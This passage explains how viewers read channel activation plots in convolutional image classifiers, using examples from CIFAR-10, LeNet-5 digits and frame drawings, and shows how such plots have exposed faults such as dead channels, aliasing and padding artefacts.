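A blogger who trained an even smaller network instead compared the same channel across many pictures. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU and max pooling, and was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, including frogs, dogs and cars.

Instead of plotting each channel directly, the blogger set every other channel to zero and ran the remaining activations backwards through the filters to produce a colour picture. Where pooling had kept only the largest of four values, the blogger copied that value into all four positions, which makes the picture slightly coarser. For the first layer, this amounts to stamping a copy of the filter's weights at each position, with a strength that depends on the activation. The input photo determines only where and how strongly the filter stamps, so a filter with large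 green weights produces green wherever it is active.

The result for channel 7 of the first layer is quite convincing. The blogger ran it on a variety of pictures and concluded that it responds to green in general rather than to any particular shape, since the original pictures were easy to recognise in the output. In a search for the picture in a batch that most strongly activated each of the 32 channels, a green frog and a red car came out on top for several channels, which also suggests that some respond mainly to colour.

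The search also found two channels that responded most strongly to the same picture, a red frog. Both outputs showed the frog's outline, one in red and one in blue. The blogger thought the channels were more likely responding to the black background than to the frog, so calling them frog channels on the basis of that picture alone would probably be wrong.

The second layer was harder to interpret, and the blogger could barely recognise a dog in the outputs of its 64 channels. Channel 9 was active at dark places in most of the pictures, but there were exceptions, so the blogger concluded that the channel probably responded to more than darkness. With only one picture, the blogger could easily have labelled the channel "responds to dark areas" and would have had little reason to doubt it.

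### Checking a suspected eye channel

A person who scans hundreds of plots for something recognisable is likely to find it, even if the plots are random. The fifth layer of the cat-and-dog network, for example, has 512 channels of 49 squares each. If the brightest square of each channel fell in a random place, about ten channels would have it over the cat's left eye. On a second photograph with the eye somewhere else, each of those ten would have a 1 in 49 chance of having its brightest square over the eye again, so on average only 0.2 of them would. Real channels can pass this test without detecting eyes specifically, because eyes are dark, round and shiny, and a channel can respond to any of these properties in both photographs. Even so, a photograph chosen after the channel has a name is much better evidence for that name than the photograph that suggested it.

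MathWorks' *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network*, an example in the MATLAB documentation, includes a test of this kind. It uses SqueezeNet, a compact network trained on photographs in a thousand classes. SqueezeNet has about 1.2 million weights, fewer than Chollet's network, but many more layers.

The example begins with a photograph of a face and the 64 channels of the first layer, conv1. Channel 22 is bright on the red areas. The channel with the largest activation is positive where a light area lies to the left of a dark one and negative where the order is reversed. The negative values are visible only because the plots show the outputs before ReLU.

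MathWorks then plots the 48 channels of a deeper layer, fire6-squeeze1x1. The strongest channel is "possibly focusing on faces", but MathWorks finds it less interesting than channels 14 and 47, which might be responding to eyes. To check this, it runs a second photograph, of a face with one eye closed, through the network and plots both channels after ReLU. It reports that both respond to individual eyes and, to some degree, to the area around the mouth.

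The check showed that "eye detector" is too narrow a name, because the response near the mouth suggests something less specific, such as a dark detail surrounded by skin. The closed eye could have been more informative. The response there should drop sharply if the channel depends on a visible iris, but might hardly change if it responds to lashes or the shape of the lid. MathWorks doesn't report which happened. The code also scales the plots separately for each photograph, so viewers can compare the brightness of the two eyes within one photograph, but not of the same eye open and closed.

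MathWorks concludes that the network has learned that eyes help distinguish between classes, and suggests that they could help it tell a leopard from a leopard-print rug. This may be true, but neither photograph shows whether the two channels affect any class score, and a photograph of a person's face is weak evidence of how the network would tell leopards from rugs.

### Moving objects in front of a camera

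With a live camera, a viewer can try hundreds of variations in a few minutes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which runs webcam images through a network and redraws all the channels of a chosen layer as the scene changes. The network that came with it was trained on photographs labeled with a thousand classes. It is nearly identical to AlexNet, which has about 60 million weights, far more than the cat-and-dog classifier.

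The best-known example is channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer, one of 256 channels with 13×13 values each. It responds to faces, although "face" was not one of the thousand classes. Users could change the scene in front of the camera and see that the channel still responded to faces at different sizes, in different poses and under different lighting. Yosinski and colleagues also describe channels for shoulders and text, which people can find by moving themselves or objects around. Such tests can rule out many simpler explanations. For instance, if a channel were responding to a lamp behind the person's head, its bright spot would stay where it was when the person moved.

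The plots also corrected names suggested by another popular method, which is to look at the patches of training photographs that activate a channel most strongly. The toolbox displays the top nine for each channel. For channel 151 these were all human faces, but the plots showed that it also responded to a cat and to lions. Channel 2 of the same layer had dog faces in its top nine, but on one photograph it also responded to flowers on a blanket, which the top nine did not show. Channel 111 responded strongly to the cat's face, and its top nine were all cats, so the two methods agreed.

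The webcam tests provide less evidence about how these channels affect the network's labels. Most rooms contain few objects from the thousand classes, so the network often had no correct label to give. Yosinski and colleagues found that camera noise alone then changed its class scores noticeably. The fifth convolutional layer was steadier, which made its channels easier to study. The researchers also warn that not all channels correspond to natural parts of objects.

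Their measurements give another reason to be careful about choosing channels by strength, which is how the MathWorks example chooses them. Across a large set of photographs and four separately trained networks, the five first-layer filters for the broadest edge patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. Choosing the strongest channel will therefore tend to select a broad edge detector, whether or not it matters more than the other channels.

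### Which channels get a name

These sources discuss very few of their channels individually. Chollet's chapter plots 992 channels across the five convolutional layers and identifies one by number. MathWorks displays 112 channels and comments on five. It decided that there were too many to examine and focused on "some of the more interesting ones". Of the 256 channels in the fifth layer of their network, Yosinski and colleagues discuss three by number.

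Choosing clear examples is reasonable for a tutorial or a tool demonstration, where a clear example teaches more than a confusing one, but it makes the examples almost useless for estimating how many channels have a simple meaning. None of these authors counted the channels that they tried and failed to name. The published examples would look the same whether the unnamed channels were just as clear as the named ones or mostly incomprehensible.

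A better estimate would start with a random sample of channels from one layer. A viewer would name each channel using one set of photographs, or record that no name seemed to fit, and then use the name to predict the channel's response to a second set. This would take an afternoon for a small classifier, since the sample doesn't have to be large. If the predictions were right for 20 of 50 channels, the true share for that layer would probably be between a quarter and just over half.

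Viewers can also get their names for features from the instructions rather than the plots. Johnson and Larson invite students to try their own photographs and ask whether they can find high-level concepts in the later layers, "Perhaps dog ears or cat eyes?" Students who read this question know what kind of answer is expected. They have several hundred blotchy grids to choose from, so one will probably have a bright patch near an ear.

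Maji and Bose (2020), in *CBIR Using Features Derived by Deep Learning*, a paper about searching for similar images, plotted activations for a photograph of a fish. They then gave Chollet's three observations in nearly the same words, with "fish fin" and "fish eye" in place of "cat ear" and "cat eye". They cite his book there, and a network trained on many kinds of photographs may well have channels that respond to fins. But they don't identify the network, the layer or the channels these two names refer to, so readers can't look at the same channels on another fish.

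## What viewers report from digits and line drawings

Channel plots are much easier to match to the input when it is a handwritten digit than when it is a photograph. A digit image is mostly blank, with a few clearly visible strokes. In a photograph of a cat, almost every patch contains something, such as fur, shadow or wallpaper, so a bright square in a plot usually has several possible causes. The simplicity of digits also makes it easy to give a channel a convincing name, even when that name is wrong.

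### Early plots on paper

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) printed the response of an entire network to a single digit. The neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, was simulated on a computer. It had a 16×16 input grid followed by three pairs of layers. The first layer of each pair detected patterns using the same connections at every position, much as a filter does. The second made the response less sensitive to exact position, much as pooling does. Every layer after the input had 24 channels, which Fukushima called cell-planes. Each channel had 16×16 cells in the first of these layers and a single cell in the last.

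Fukushima trained the network without labels by showing it the digits 0 to 4, each 20 times at random positions. Each time, cells that responded more strongly than their neighbours strengthened their connections to the active inputs, and the other cells in the same channel copied the change. By the end, each digit excited only one of the 24 cells in the last layer, and that cell responded to none of the other four digits.

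The printed figure shows the network's response to a "4". A thin-lined square outlines each channel. Inside it, each cell is a small square that is darker when its output is larger. Not counting the input, the six layers contain 11,064 cells, about a third as many as one first-layer channel of the cat-and-dog network, so the whole response fits in one figure.

Fukushima explains how to read the squares but doesn't say what any of these channels detect. He describes detectors in a different figure, which sketches how a trained network might respond to the letter A. In the sketch, one channel responds to the peak at the top of the letter. A cell in a later layer responds only if the peak and two other features are in the right arrangement and there are no irrelevant features, such as loose line ends. He warns that this is only an example and that training won't always produce these detectors.

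The cells in the last layer are an exception, because Fukushima tested them. Shifted, distorted, incomplete and noisy versions of a digit excited the same cell as the original. It is therefore reasonable to call one of these cells a "4 detector", as long as the only alternatives are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network could also learn to tell all ten digits apart, but small changes in its settings or in how he presented the digits had a critical effect.

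In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues printed a smaller but more informative figure. It shows one digit, the weights of one filter and the resulting channel side by side, so a reader can check why the channel is bright where it is. They trained the network with labels, mostly on digits from real US ZIP codes, and it mislabelled 3.4% of the test digits. They chose digits because the task was relatively simple, with black or white pixels, little clutter around the digit and only ten classes. The black or white pixels and the lack of clutter also make the channels easier to read.

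### A 7 in LeNet-5

LeNet-5, a later digit network by LeCun's team, became the standard teaching example. Kainz's lecture notes, *Deep Learning*, describe a demonstration of LeNet that he dates to 1995. Digits move across the input while the screen shows the network's answer and, on the left, the activations of its layers. Because a filter has the same weights everywhere, viewers can see its response move along with the digit. The network still recognises a 5 when it shifts, but this has limits. In *Shift Invariance*, LeCun shows a 4 that LeNet-5 no longer recognises once it has moved too far down.

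Kainz describes the first layer as mostly detecting vertical and horizontal edges and enhancing contrast, and the next as having "higher level features" that still follow the layout of the digit. The sizes of the channels and their receptive fields help explain this impression.

| Stage of LeNet-5 | Channels | Size of each channel | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 6 | 28×28 | 5 pixels |
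| First pooling layer | 6 | 14×14 | 6 pixels |
| Second convolutional layer | 16 | 10×10 | 14 pixels |
| Second pooling layer | 16 | 5×5 | 16 pixels |

The input is 32×32 pixels, and the digit fits in a box of about 20×20. Suppose the digit is a 7 with an upright stem two pixels wide. LeNet-5 has 5×5 filters, but the 3×3 edge filter from the worked example is enough to show what happens.

```
one row through the stem     0  0  1  1  0  0
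edge filter (-1, 0, 1)          3  3 -3 -3
after ReLU                      3  3  0  0
```

After ReLU, the stem appears as a bright line of the same width, shifted one pixel to the left, so the plot of an edge filter looks like a copy of the stroke. (LeNet-5 instead uses an S-shaped function that keeps negative values, so the stem would appear as a bright line next to a dark one.) As in the worked example, the filter doesn't respond to horizontal edges, so the top bar of the 7 disappears except at its ends. The same filter turned on its side would show the bar but not the stem. In both cases, a viewer who knows the input can easily see which part of the 7 is missing.

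*An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) presents a display of networks trained on handwritten digits, which users can try with their own input. In a screenshot for an 8, the first convolutional layer has six channels and the second has sixteen, as in LeNet-5. All six channels in the first layer still look like an 8, though some are blurred and others look more like an outline. The sixteen channels in the second layer contain edges and lines, mostly horizontal or diagonal, and no longer look like digits.

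The second-layer plots mainly retain where something occurred. Each square depends on a region 14 pixels wide, which can cover almost half the area of the digit. If a channel detects the corner of a 7, its plot shows a bright patch at the top right, but the patch doesn't have to look like a corner. The plot is still fairly easy to interpret because the digits have a standard size and position, so the top right of the plot corresponds to the top right of the digit. Photographs lack this regularity, since a feature such as a cat's ear could be anywhere in the image.

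LeNet-5 is also small enough to trace by hand. Six of the sixteen channels in its second convolutional layer take input from only three first-layer channels each, so each of the six has 75 weights and a bias. By comparison, a fifth-layer filter in the cat-and-dog network has 2,304 weights.

Even in the first layer, though, it can be hard to tell from digits what a channel detects. A stroke is so thin that its two edges are only a few pixels apart. A filter for thin vertical lines, with −1, 2 and −1 in its columns, would turn the row above into −3, 3, 3, −3, or 0, 3, 3, 0 after ReLU. This is the same bright line as before, moved by one pixel, and few viewers would notice the difference. A large filled square, which no ordinary digit contains, would distinguish the two filters. After ReLU, the edge filter responds only along the square's left side, while the line filter responds along both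 the left and right sides.

### Hinges and bars

In *Kinematic analysis of structural mechanics based on convolutional neural network*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2024) trained a classifier to label drawings of flat frames as stable or unstable. The drawings are even more regular than digits, since each frame is made of straight bars. The bars can rotate where they meet at a hinge, but not at a rigid joint. A triangle with three hinges keeps its shape under load, but a quadrilateral with four hinges collapses.

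The researchers drew only 24 frames, 12 of each class. They rendered each one from nine distances, turned every picture to nine angles and shifted it to nine positions, which gave 729 pictures per frame and 17,496 in total. The pictures are in colour and measure 256×256 pixels.

The network has six convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, ReLU and max pooling. These layers have 4, 4, 8, 8, 16 and 16 channels, and two small layers turn the output of the last one into a score. The network has 8,757 weights and biases, which is very small even for a digit classifier.

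The network labelled every test picture correctly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the same frames had appeared in training at other sizes, angles and positions. They therefore drew ten new frames and made 729 pictures of each. The network labelled 93.7% of these correctly, which is impressive for its small size, but ten frames are a small sample, and the errors, about 459 pictures, could all have come from one frame. VGG-16, pretrained on photographs, reached 89.2% on the new frames after the researchers retrained its last two convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top.

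Zhang and colleagues then ran one test picture through their own network and plotted the four channels of the first layer. They write that the second channel "should be a hinge detector" and the fourth a bar detector, but they don't label the other two.

A network that correctly labels squares with rigid corners as stable and squares with hinged corners as unstable must be using some property of the hinge symbols, because nothing else in the drawings distinguishes the two. This is a good reason to expect a hinge detector somewhere in the network.

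But the property may just be colour. In the example drawings that explain the task, the bars are black and the hinges are red circles. A 3×3 patch can fit only a tiny circle, but it is large enough to distinguish red from black.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Red minus green | 1 minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| White ground | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black bar | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red hinge | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

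A filter can compute either of the last two columns from a single pixel, without any information about shape. One would give a plot of only the hinges, and the other a plot of only the bars.

Zhang and colleagues also tried feature visualisation on the first layer, and the results make this explanation more likely. The second channel responded most to red patches. The researchers took this as further support for the hinge interpretation, but it is at least as consistent with a channel that responds to anything red.

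The name "hinge detector" is accurate only if the channel responds to hinges at every size and angle, and stays dark on rigid joints and on red marks that are not hinges. The fourth channel is a "bar detector" only if it responds to long, thin shapes rather than to darkness. If it is equally bright on bars at every angle, darkness is the simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues didn't report any tests with altered drawings, so neither name has been properly checked.

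The names may still be useful within this set of drawings. If only hinges are red, a channel that responds to red marks every hinge, and later layers can use it to find them. But the channel would not respond to black hinges in another drawing.

The paper contains no channel plots for the later layers, although all 56 channels would fit on one page. It does include a class heatmap from the last convolutional layer for one unstable frame. The heatmap highlights a hinged quadrilateral, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this led the network to classify the frame as unstable. That would be the correct reason, but the heatmap doesn't show whether the network responded to the four hinges, the missing diagonal bar or the general outline. Each square in the last layer depends on a region up to 158 pixels wide, more than half the width of the picture.

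### Why simple drawings help, and what they hide

The blank background, which photographs rarely have, probably helps viewers most. Wherever a filter covers a patch of constant brightness c, it outputs b + c · Σw, the bias plus c times the sum of its weights. This value is the same wherever the filter sees only background, so the background appears as one flat tone. With a 3×3 filter, any pixel in the plot that differs from this tone must be within one pixel of a mark, except near the border if the network pads the image.

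Whoever draws a frame can also save the exact coordinates of each hinge. A computer can then count how many hinges a channel responds to and how often it responds elsewhere, so nobody has to judge the plots by eye. Game boards offer the same advantage. When a digit network is trained on a secret labelling rule, whoever set the rule also knows what the network was supposed to learn.

When a layer has few channels, viewers are less tempted to pick out the clearest ones. Zhang and colleagues published all four channels of their first layer, so readers can also see the two channels without names.

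However, channels are too easy to name when a drawing has only a few kinds of parts. If a drawing contains only bars and hinges on a blank background, any channel that isn't uniform must distinguish bars, hinges or both from the background. A viewer can therefore describe almost every channel in terms of bars and hinges, even if its weights are random. With photographs, a viewer has hundreds of channels in which to find a coincidental match, but with these drawings a single channel is enough.

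Imperial College London's online demonstration *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)* has four channels in its first convolutional layer and eight in its second. It tells users to look for edges in the first layer and "digit components" in the second. But any stroke of a digit is a component of it, so a bright patch on any stroke will seem to confirm what the user expected.

### Drawings that would test the names

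Anyone with the trained network could start by printing the 27 weights of the frame classifier's second channel. If the weights for red are positive, those for green and blue are negative, and each colour's weights are similar at all nine positions, the channel responds mainly to colour. In later layers, where the receptive fields are large enough for a whole hinge, testing with new drawings would be more practical. The table shows what four simple explanations predict.

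| Drawing | Responds to red | Responds to small circles | Responds to meeting lines | Responds to hinges of any colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red hinge | Bright | Bright | Bright | Bright |
| Red bar with no hinge | Bright | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Black circle away from the bars | Dark | Bright | Dark | Dark |
| Black bars crossing without a circle | Dark | Dark | Bright | Dark |
| Hinge recoloured black | Dark | Bright | Bright | Bright |

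Shrinking, turning or shifting the ordinary hinge can't show which of these explanations is right. The training drawings should help test the explanation based on crossing bars, because they show rigid joints as bars that meet without a hinge symbol. But if hinges are always red circles, the training drawings can't show whether the response is to the colour or the shape.

A real channel may not match any column exactly. For instance, it could respond strongly to red circles and half as strongly to black ones. The drawings would still show that the channel's name needs to mention colour. They would also be quick to make, since a computer can recolour every hinge in the set within minutes, and Zhang and colleagues have published their pictures and code. Someone who retrains the network would have to find the suspected hinge channel again, because it might not be the second one.

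The same approach works for digits. Suppose a second-layer channel is bright on the loops of a 6 and an 8, and someone calls it a loop detector. If the name is right, the response should drop for a 6 with a small gap in its loop, which has almost the same curves but no closed loop. The response should remain for a small square, which is a closed loop without curves. The drawings should all have the same stroke width, because thickness can also affect the response. Imperial College London advises users who draw their own digits to make the strokes bold, since its network may miss thin lines.

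## Faults that channel plots have exposed

Identifying a broken channel usually doesn't require guessing what it means, as calling it a hinge detector or an ear detector does. A channel that outputs zero for every picture is useless whatever it was supposed to detect, and a bright line in the plot of a blank picture can't come from anything in the picture. Such a diagnosis can also be tested by repairing the fault and measuring whether the expected change occurs. The best-documented cases come from networks much larger than the cat-and-dog classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to small ones.

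### How a channel dies

The edge filter from the worked example has −1, 0 and 1 in its columns. With pixel values between 0 and 1, its largest possible sum is 3, for a patch with a black left column and a white right column. If the bias is −3.5, the value before ReLU is never above −0.5, so the channel is zero for every picture.

A single training step can make a bias negative enough to leave its channel dead. Each step multiplies the gradient of the error by a step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight or bias. Suppose the bias is 0 and its gradient is 5. The gradient can be that large because the bias affects every position in the channel and the contributions add up. A learning rate of 0.01 moves the bias to −0.05, which has little effect, but a learning rate of 1 moves it to −5, which leaves the channel dead unless the weights, which change in the same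 step, happen to compensate.

The channel then has no way to correct itself. The gradient for one of its weights is a sum over all positions:

gradient = Σ (effect of the output on the error) · (slope of ReLU) · (input under the weight)

The slope of ReLU is 1 where the value before ReLU is positive and 0 where it is negative. In a dead channel the slope is 0 at every position of every training picture, so the gradient for each of its weights is 0 and the weights don't change. Google's *best practices*, a course page on training networks, says such a unit may never recover. In a deeper layer, the channels that feed the dead one are still changing, and they could make its values before ReLU positive again. A first-layer channel can't recover this way, because its inputs are the training pictures, which don't change. Only some other part of the training procedure could revive it, such as a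 rule that shrinks all weights and biases a little at every step.

*The RELU function family*, a set of lecture notes, warns that half of a network's neurons can end up dead, especially with a large learning rate. This claim is based on experience rather than measurement. Google recommends lowering the learning rate.

### Telling dead channels from silent ones

A channel whose plot is blank for one image, like those Chollet found in his later layers, may be dead or may just not respond to that image. The notes for Stanford's CS231n course recommend looking for channels that are zero for many different inputs, because these can indicate dead filters and can be a symptom of a high learning rate.

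A small classifier can be checked on its whole training set. If a channel is zero at every position of all 2,000 training photographs, its gradient is exactly zero, so the gradient from those photographs can't repair it. A program can check for this in one pass by recording each channel's largest value. Recording the value before ReLU is better because it also shows how far the channel is from working. A channel whose largest value is −0.01 might become active again after a small change in the layer below, while one that never gets above −40 almost certainly won't.

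The CS231n notes also describe how the plots normally change during training. In networks with ReLU, activations usually start out dense and blobby, then become sparser and more localised. The dense start is expected because the initial weights are random and centred on zero, so about half of the sums are positive. The notes give no figures for how sparse the plots should become, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to plot the outputs for the same few pictures at several points in training. Channels that gradually become sparser are probably fine, but a group that goes blank on every picture within a few steps suggests that the learning rate is too high.

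Dead channels remain a problem in recent, much larger networks. ConvNeXt is a family of convolutional networks. When it is trained on pictures with parts hidden, some of its layers produce dead or saturated channels and many of the other channels become redundant, according to *BenthicDINO* (2026), a paper about sonar images. The next version, ConvNeXt V2, adds a step that measures each channel's overall strength and rescales the channels relative to one another. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) also says this step protects against dead or over-dominant channels. Both papers give this as background, so they are second-hand evidence that the step works. A shared colour scale is best for finding this fault, because it distinguishes a channel stuck at a high value from one stuck at zero.

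### Two layers of an AlexNet-style network

The best-known example of pictures leading to a better network is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014). Zeiler and Fergus trained a copy of AlexNet on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. They found that the first layer's filters, which are 11×11 and move four pixels at a time, covered very fine and very broad patterns but little in between, and that some features looked "dead". In the second layer they saw aliasing, false patterns that appear when a layer samples its input too sparsely.

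A row of fine stripes shows how aliasing arises. Suppose a filter's response peaks every five pixels.

```
every position   9 6 1 1 6 9 6 1 1 6 9 6 1 1 6 9 6 1 1 6 9
every second     9   1   6   6   1   9   1   6   6   1   9
every fourth     9       6       1       1       6       9
```

Sampling the response at every second position keeps the peaks about five pixels apart. Sampling it at every fourth position leaves only one fall and rise in 20 pixels, so the fine stripes become a single broad one. Later layers receive only these numbers, which don't distinguish the false stripe from a real one.

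Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters to 7×7 and its step to two pixels. The new first layer had more distinctive features and fewer dead ones, and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. The share of validation photographs that the network labelled wrongly fell from 40.5% to 38.4%, and the share for which the correct class wasn't among its top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

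The first-layer pictures behind this diagnosis show the filters' weights. The second-layer pictures are projections back to pixels from a single strong activation, made with a finer version of the blogger's method for the CIFAR-10 network. Neither kind is a channel plot in the strict sense. A feature that looks "dead" in a picture of weights is also not necessarily a dead channel, because a filter with weights near zero would output roughly its bias everywhere, which could be above zero.

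It is hard to say how much of the improvement in accuracy came from the repair, because the new network also had a larger step in its second layer and more connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet had left some out to split the work between two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus could have isolated the effect by changing only the first layer. The disappearance of the aliasing is more direct evidence for their diagnosis, since a smaller step in the first layer should remove it.

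### Lines that are not in the picture

Many networks surround each layer's input with a border of zeros, called padding, so that the output grid stays the same size. The zeros act like black pixels. If the input is a uniform grid of ones, the edge filter gives this:

```
input with padding     output after ReLU

0 0 0 0 0 0            2 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0            3 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0            3 0 0 0
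0 1 1 1 1 0            2 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The filter is responding to the edge between the padding and the picture. The next layer processes the resulting line like any other input and adds its own border effect, so the disturbance can spread inwards layer by layer.

In *Mind the Pad* (2021), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found such lines while investigating a traffic-light detector, a larger network that locates objects instead of labelling whole pictures. The detector would find a clearly visible light in one video frame and miss it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. The researchers averaged the 512 channels of the layer used to find small objects and saw lines that matched nothing in the street scenes.

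The network was fed an input of zeros to separate the lines from the scenery. The average plot of the first layer was uniform, as it should be. The average plot of the second layer had a border one cell wide, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. The border grew thicker in later layers, and from about the eighth layer it began to spread towards the middle.

The lines raised the detector's score for "background" in a band near the top of the picture and lowered its score for "traffic light", so the detector should miss lights there and find them elsewhere. In one street scene, a light inside the band scored only 7%, and shifting the picture up or down made it detectable again. The researchers then placed a single light at a different location in each of many pictures, and the score dropped exactly where the band was.

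To fix this, they replaced the zeros with mirrored copies of the values at the border. The lines largely disappeared from the average plots, and the detector found lights in its former blind spots even before retraining. They then retrained it with the new padding. The table shows its average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more of the lights and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least the stated amount.

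| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |

### One extra pixel

The border effects differed between the four sides, and Alsallakh and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between picture size and step size. Suppose a layer has 3×3 filters that move two pixels at a time. Its input is 224 pixels wide with one column of padding on each side, which makes 226 columns. Each filter fits in 112 positions across the input, which cover 2 · 111 + 3 = 225 columns, so it uses the padding on the left but never reaches the padding on the right. With an input 225 pixels wide, it uses both.

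Photo classifiers commonly take 224×224 pictures. Alsallakh and colleagues found that in several of these classifiers, the average filter was clearly lopsided in a few layers, mostly near the layers that shrink the grid. When they retrained on 225×225 pictures, filling the extra row and column with a constant, the filters became much more symmetrical. Accuracy rose slightly in all five classifiers they tested, by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points. To check whether larger pictures alone could explain the gains, they also retrained two of the networks on 226×226 pictures, which brought no further improvement.

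The cat-and-dog network has no padding, so it can't produce these lines. But it ignores the last six rows and columns of each photograph, a related fault that Alsallakh and colleagues call uneven erosion. Working backwards from the fifth layer shows that a 174×174-pixel photograph would produce the same 7×7 grids with nothing left over. The loss probably matters little for cats, which are rarely at the edge of a photograph.

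### A routine for finding faults

Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned these checks into a general procedure in a follow-up paper, *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*. The user feeds the network a uniform picture, random noise, or a uniform picture with one simple object added, then averages all the channels in each layer. A fault that recurs in many channels stands out in the average, while the ordinary responses partly blur together. If a layer looks suspicious, the user inspects its individual channels.

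The added object exposed a different fault in DeepLab-V3, a large network that labels every pixel of a street scene. One of its layers responded to a single object with nine bright areas. The layer's filters have gaps between their weights, and the distance between the bright areas matched the size of the gaps. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, so a small object passes under each in turn and can produce nine bright areas.

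Someone who checks only the averages will miss a dead channel, though, because one blank channel among 512 barely changes the mean. According to the follow-up, lopsided filters also aren't always a fault, since they can reflect the training pictures, such as the many vertical strokes in handwritten digits. For a small digit classifier, this is a serious alternative explanation. Retraining with a different picture size or type of padding would help to settle the cause, because lopsidedness that comes from the digits should remain.

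### Repairs as evidence

Tests like this give the diagnosis of a fault stronger support than the name given to a channel. "Hinge detector" was a plausible name for the frame classifier's second channel, but nobody tested whether the channel behaved as the name implied. The padding diagnosis led to predictions about where the traffic-light detector would fail and what would help, and both were correct. However, the diagnosis explains only the fault, and even if all 512 of the detector's channels were free of lines, it might still be impossible to name what they detect.

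Accuracy is not always the right thing to measure after a repair. Lowering the learning rate may leave a network with fewer dead channels and better accuracy, but it changes the whole course of training, so the dead channels may have had little to do with the improvement. Deleting the dead channels tests the diagnosis more directly. They pass only zeros to the next layer, so every score on the tested pictures should stay the same. To find out whether they were hurting performance, one could give them new random weights, continue training, and compare the result with a copy trained for equally long without the change. One dead channel might well matter in the frame classifier, where it would be a quarter of the first layer, but reviving one in a layer of 512 may make no measurable difference even if the diagnosis was correct.

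## Comparisons with untrained networks and with other ways of reading a layer

Repairing a fault tests the diagnosis, but most published channel plots come from networks with no fault to repair. Comparisons can instead test the usual interpretation of these plots, that early layers find edges and later layers find concepts. If the edges in the early plots come from training, they should be missing from the plots of an untrained copy. If the later plots are unreadable because the network has discarded the photograph's details, a computer shouldn't be able to recover those details from the same layer.

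### Edges without training

Before training starts, a program fills the filters with random numbers. By default, PyTorch, a widely used programming library, draws each weight uniformly between −a and a, where a = 1/√(ck²), c is the number of input channels and k is the width of the filter (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023, *The Power of Linear Combinations*). For a 3×3 filter on a greyscale picture, a is 1/3. The two filters below have made-up weights within that range and a bias of zero. Their input is the picture from the first worked example, black on the left and white on the right.

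```
filter A                  filter B

 0.2 -0.1  0.3            -0.3  0.1  0.2
-0.2  0.3  0.1             0.1 -0.3  0.3
 0.3 -0.1 -0.2            -0.2  0.1 -0.1

every row of the output   every row of the output
0  0.2  0.3  0.6          0  0.4  0.3 -0.1

after ReLU                after ReLU
0  0.2  0.3  0.6          0  0.4  0.3  0
```

Filter A produces a blurred copy of the picture. Filter B produces a bright vertical line where black meets white, much like the hand-made edge filter, although its weights follow no obvious pattern. Uniform areas, such as the blank backgrounds of the line drawings, produce flat output whatever the weights are, so a plot can vary only where the picture varies.

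For this picture, we can work out how often each kind of plot appears, as long as the weights are independent and their range is centred on zero. The white side stays bright if the nine weights add up to more than zero, which happens half the time. The channel is blank if the weights add up to less than zero in the right column, in the right and middle columns together, and in all three columns. By a standard result on random walks, this has a probability of 5/16. The other 3/16 of filters draw only a line at the boundary. In a layer of 32 random filters, about 16 would show the white area, 6 only a line and 10 nothing. A real photograph has edges at many angles, so fewer channels would be blank. Chollet's colour recipe would stretch even the faintest non-blank channel to full contrast.

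*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect in saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's score. The paper analyses a network with one random 3×3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel contributes to nine outputs, and its effect on the score is the sum of its weights for the outputs that ReLU lets through. In a uniform area, ReLU lets through either all nine or none, so every pixel there has the same effect. Near an edge, it lets through only some, so the edge stands out.

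Adebayo and colleagues say only that the same principle may apply to stacked layers, and they didn't test channel plots. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a large photo classifier, with random ones, starting at the top. Some kinds of saliency map still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

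### How well random filters classify

Random filters can also be useful for classification. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues reported that a one-layer network with random filters reached 53% accuracy on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, when only the classifier on top was trained. Training the filters as well raised accuracy to just 54.2%. Saxe, Koh and colleagues investigated why random filters do so well in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011).

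If the input to a filter is a pattern of regular stripes, the output has stripes with the same spacing and direction, only stronger or weaker. A random filter weakens some stripes more than others by chance. For networks that square the outputs and add them up over an area, Saxe and colleagues proved that the input with the strongest response is close to the stripes that the filter weakens least, wherever those stripes begin. A random filter therefore has a preferred spacing and direction, as a trained edge detector does. The proof excludes filters that respond most to uniform brightness, and it doesn't cover max pooling after ReLU, which small classifiers normally use.

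Saxe and colleagues compared random and trained filters in eleven designs. On greyscale pictures from CIFAR-10, the best design with random filters reached 53.2% accuracy and the best with trained filters reached 59.5%. A classifier applied directly to the pixels reached 28.2%. Many trained networks did worse than random networks that had a different filter or pooling size. These accuracies are mainly of historical interest, since a small modern network can label more than 91% of the colour versions correctly.

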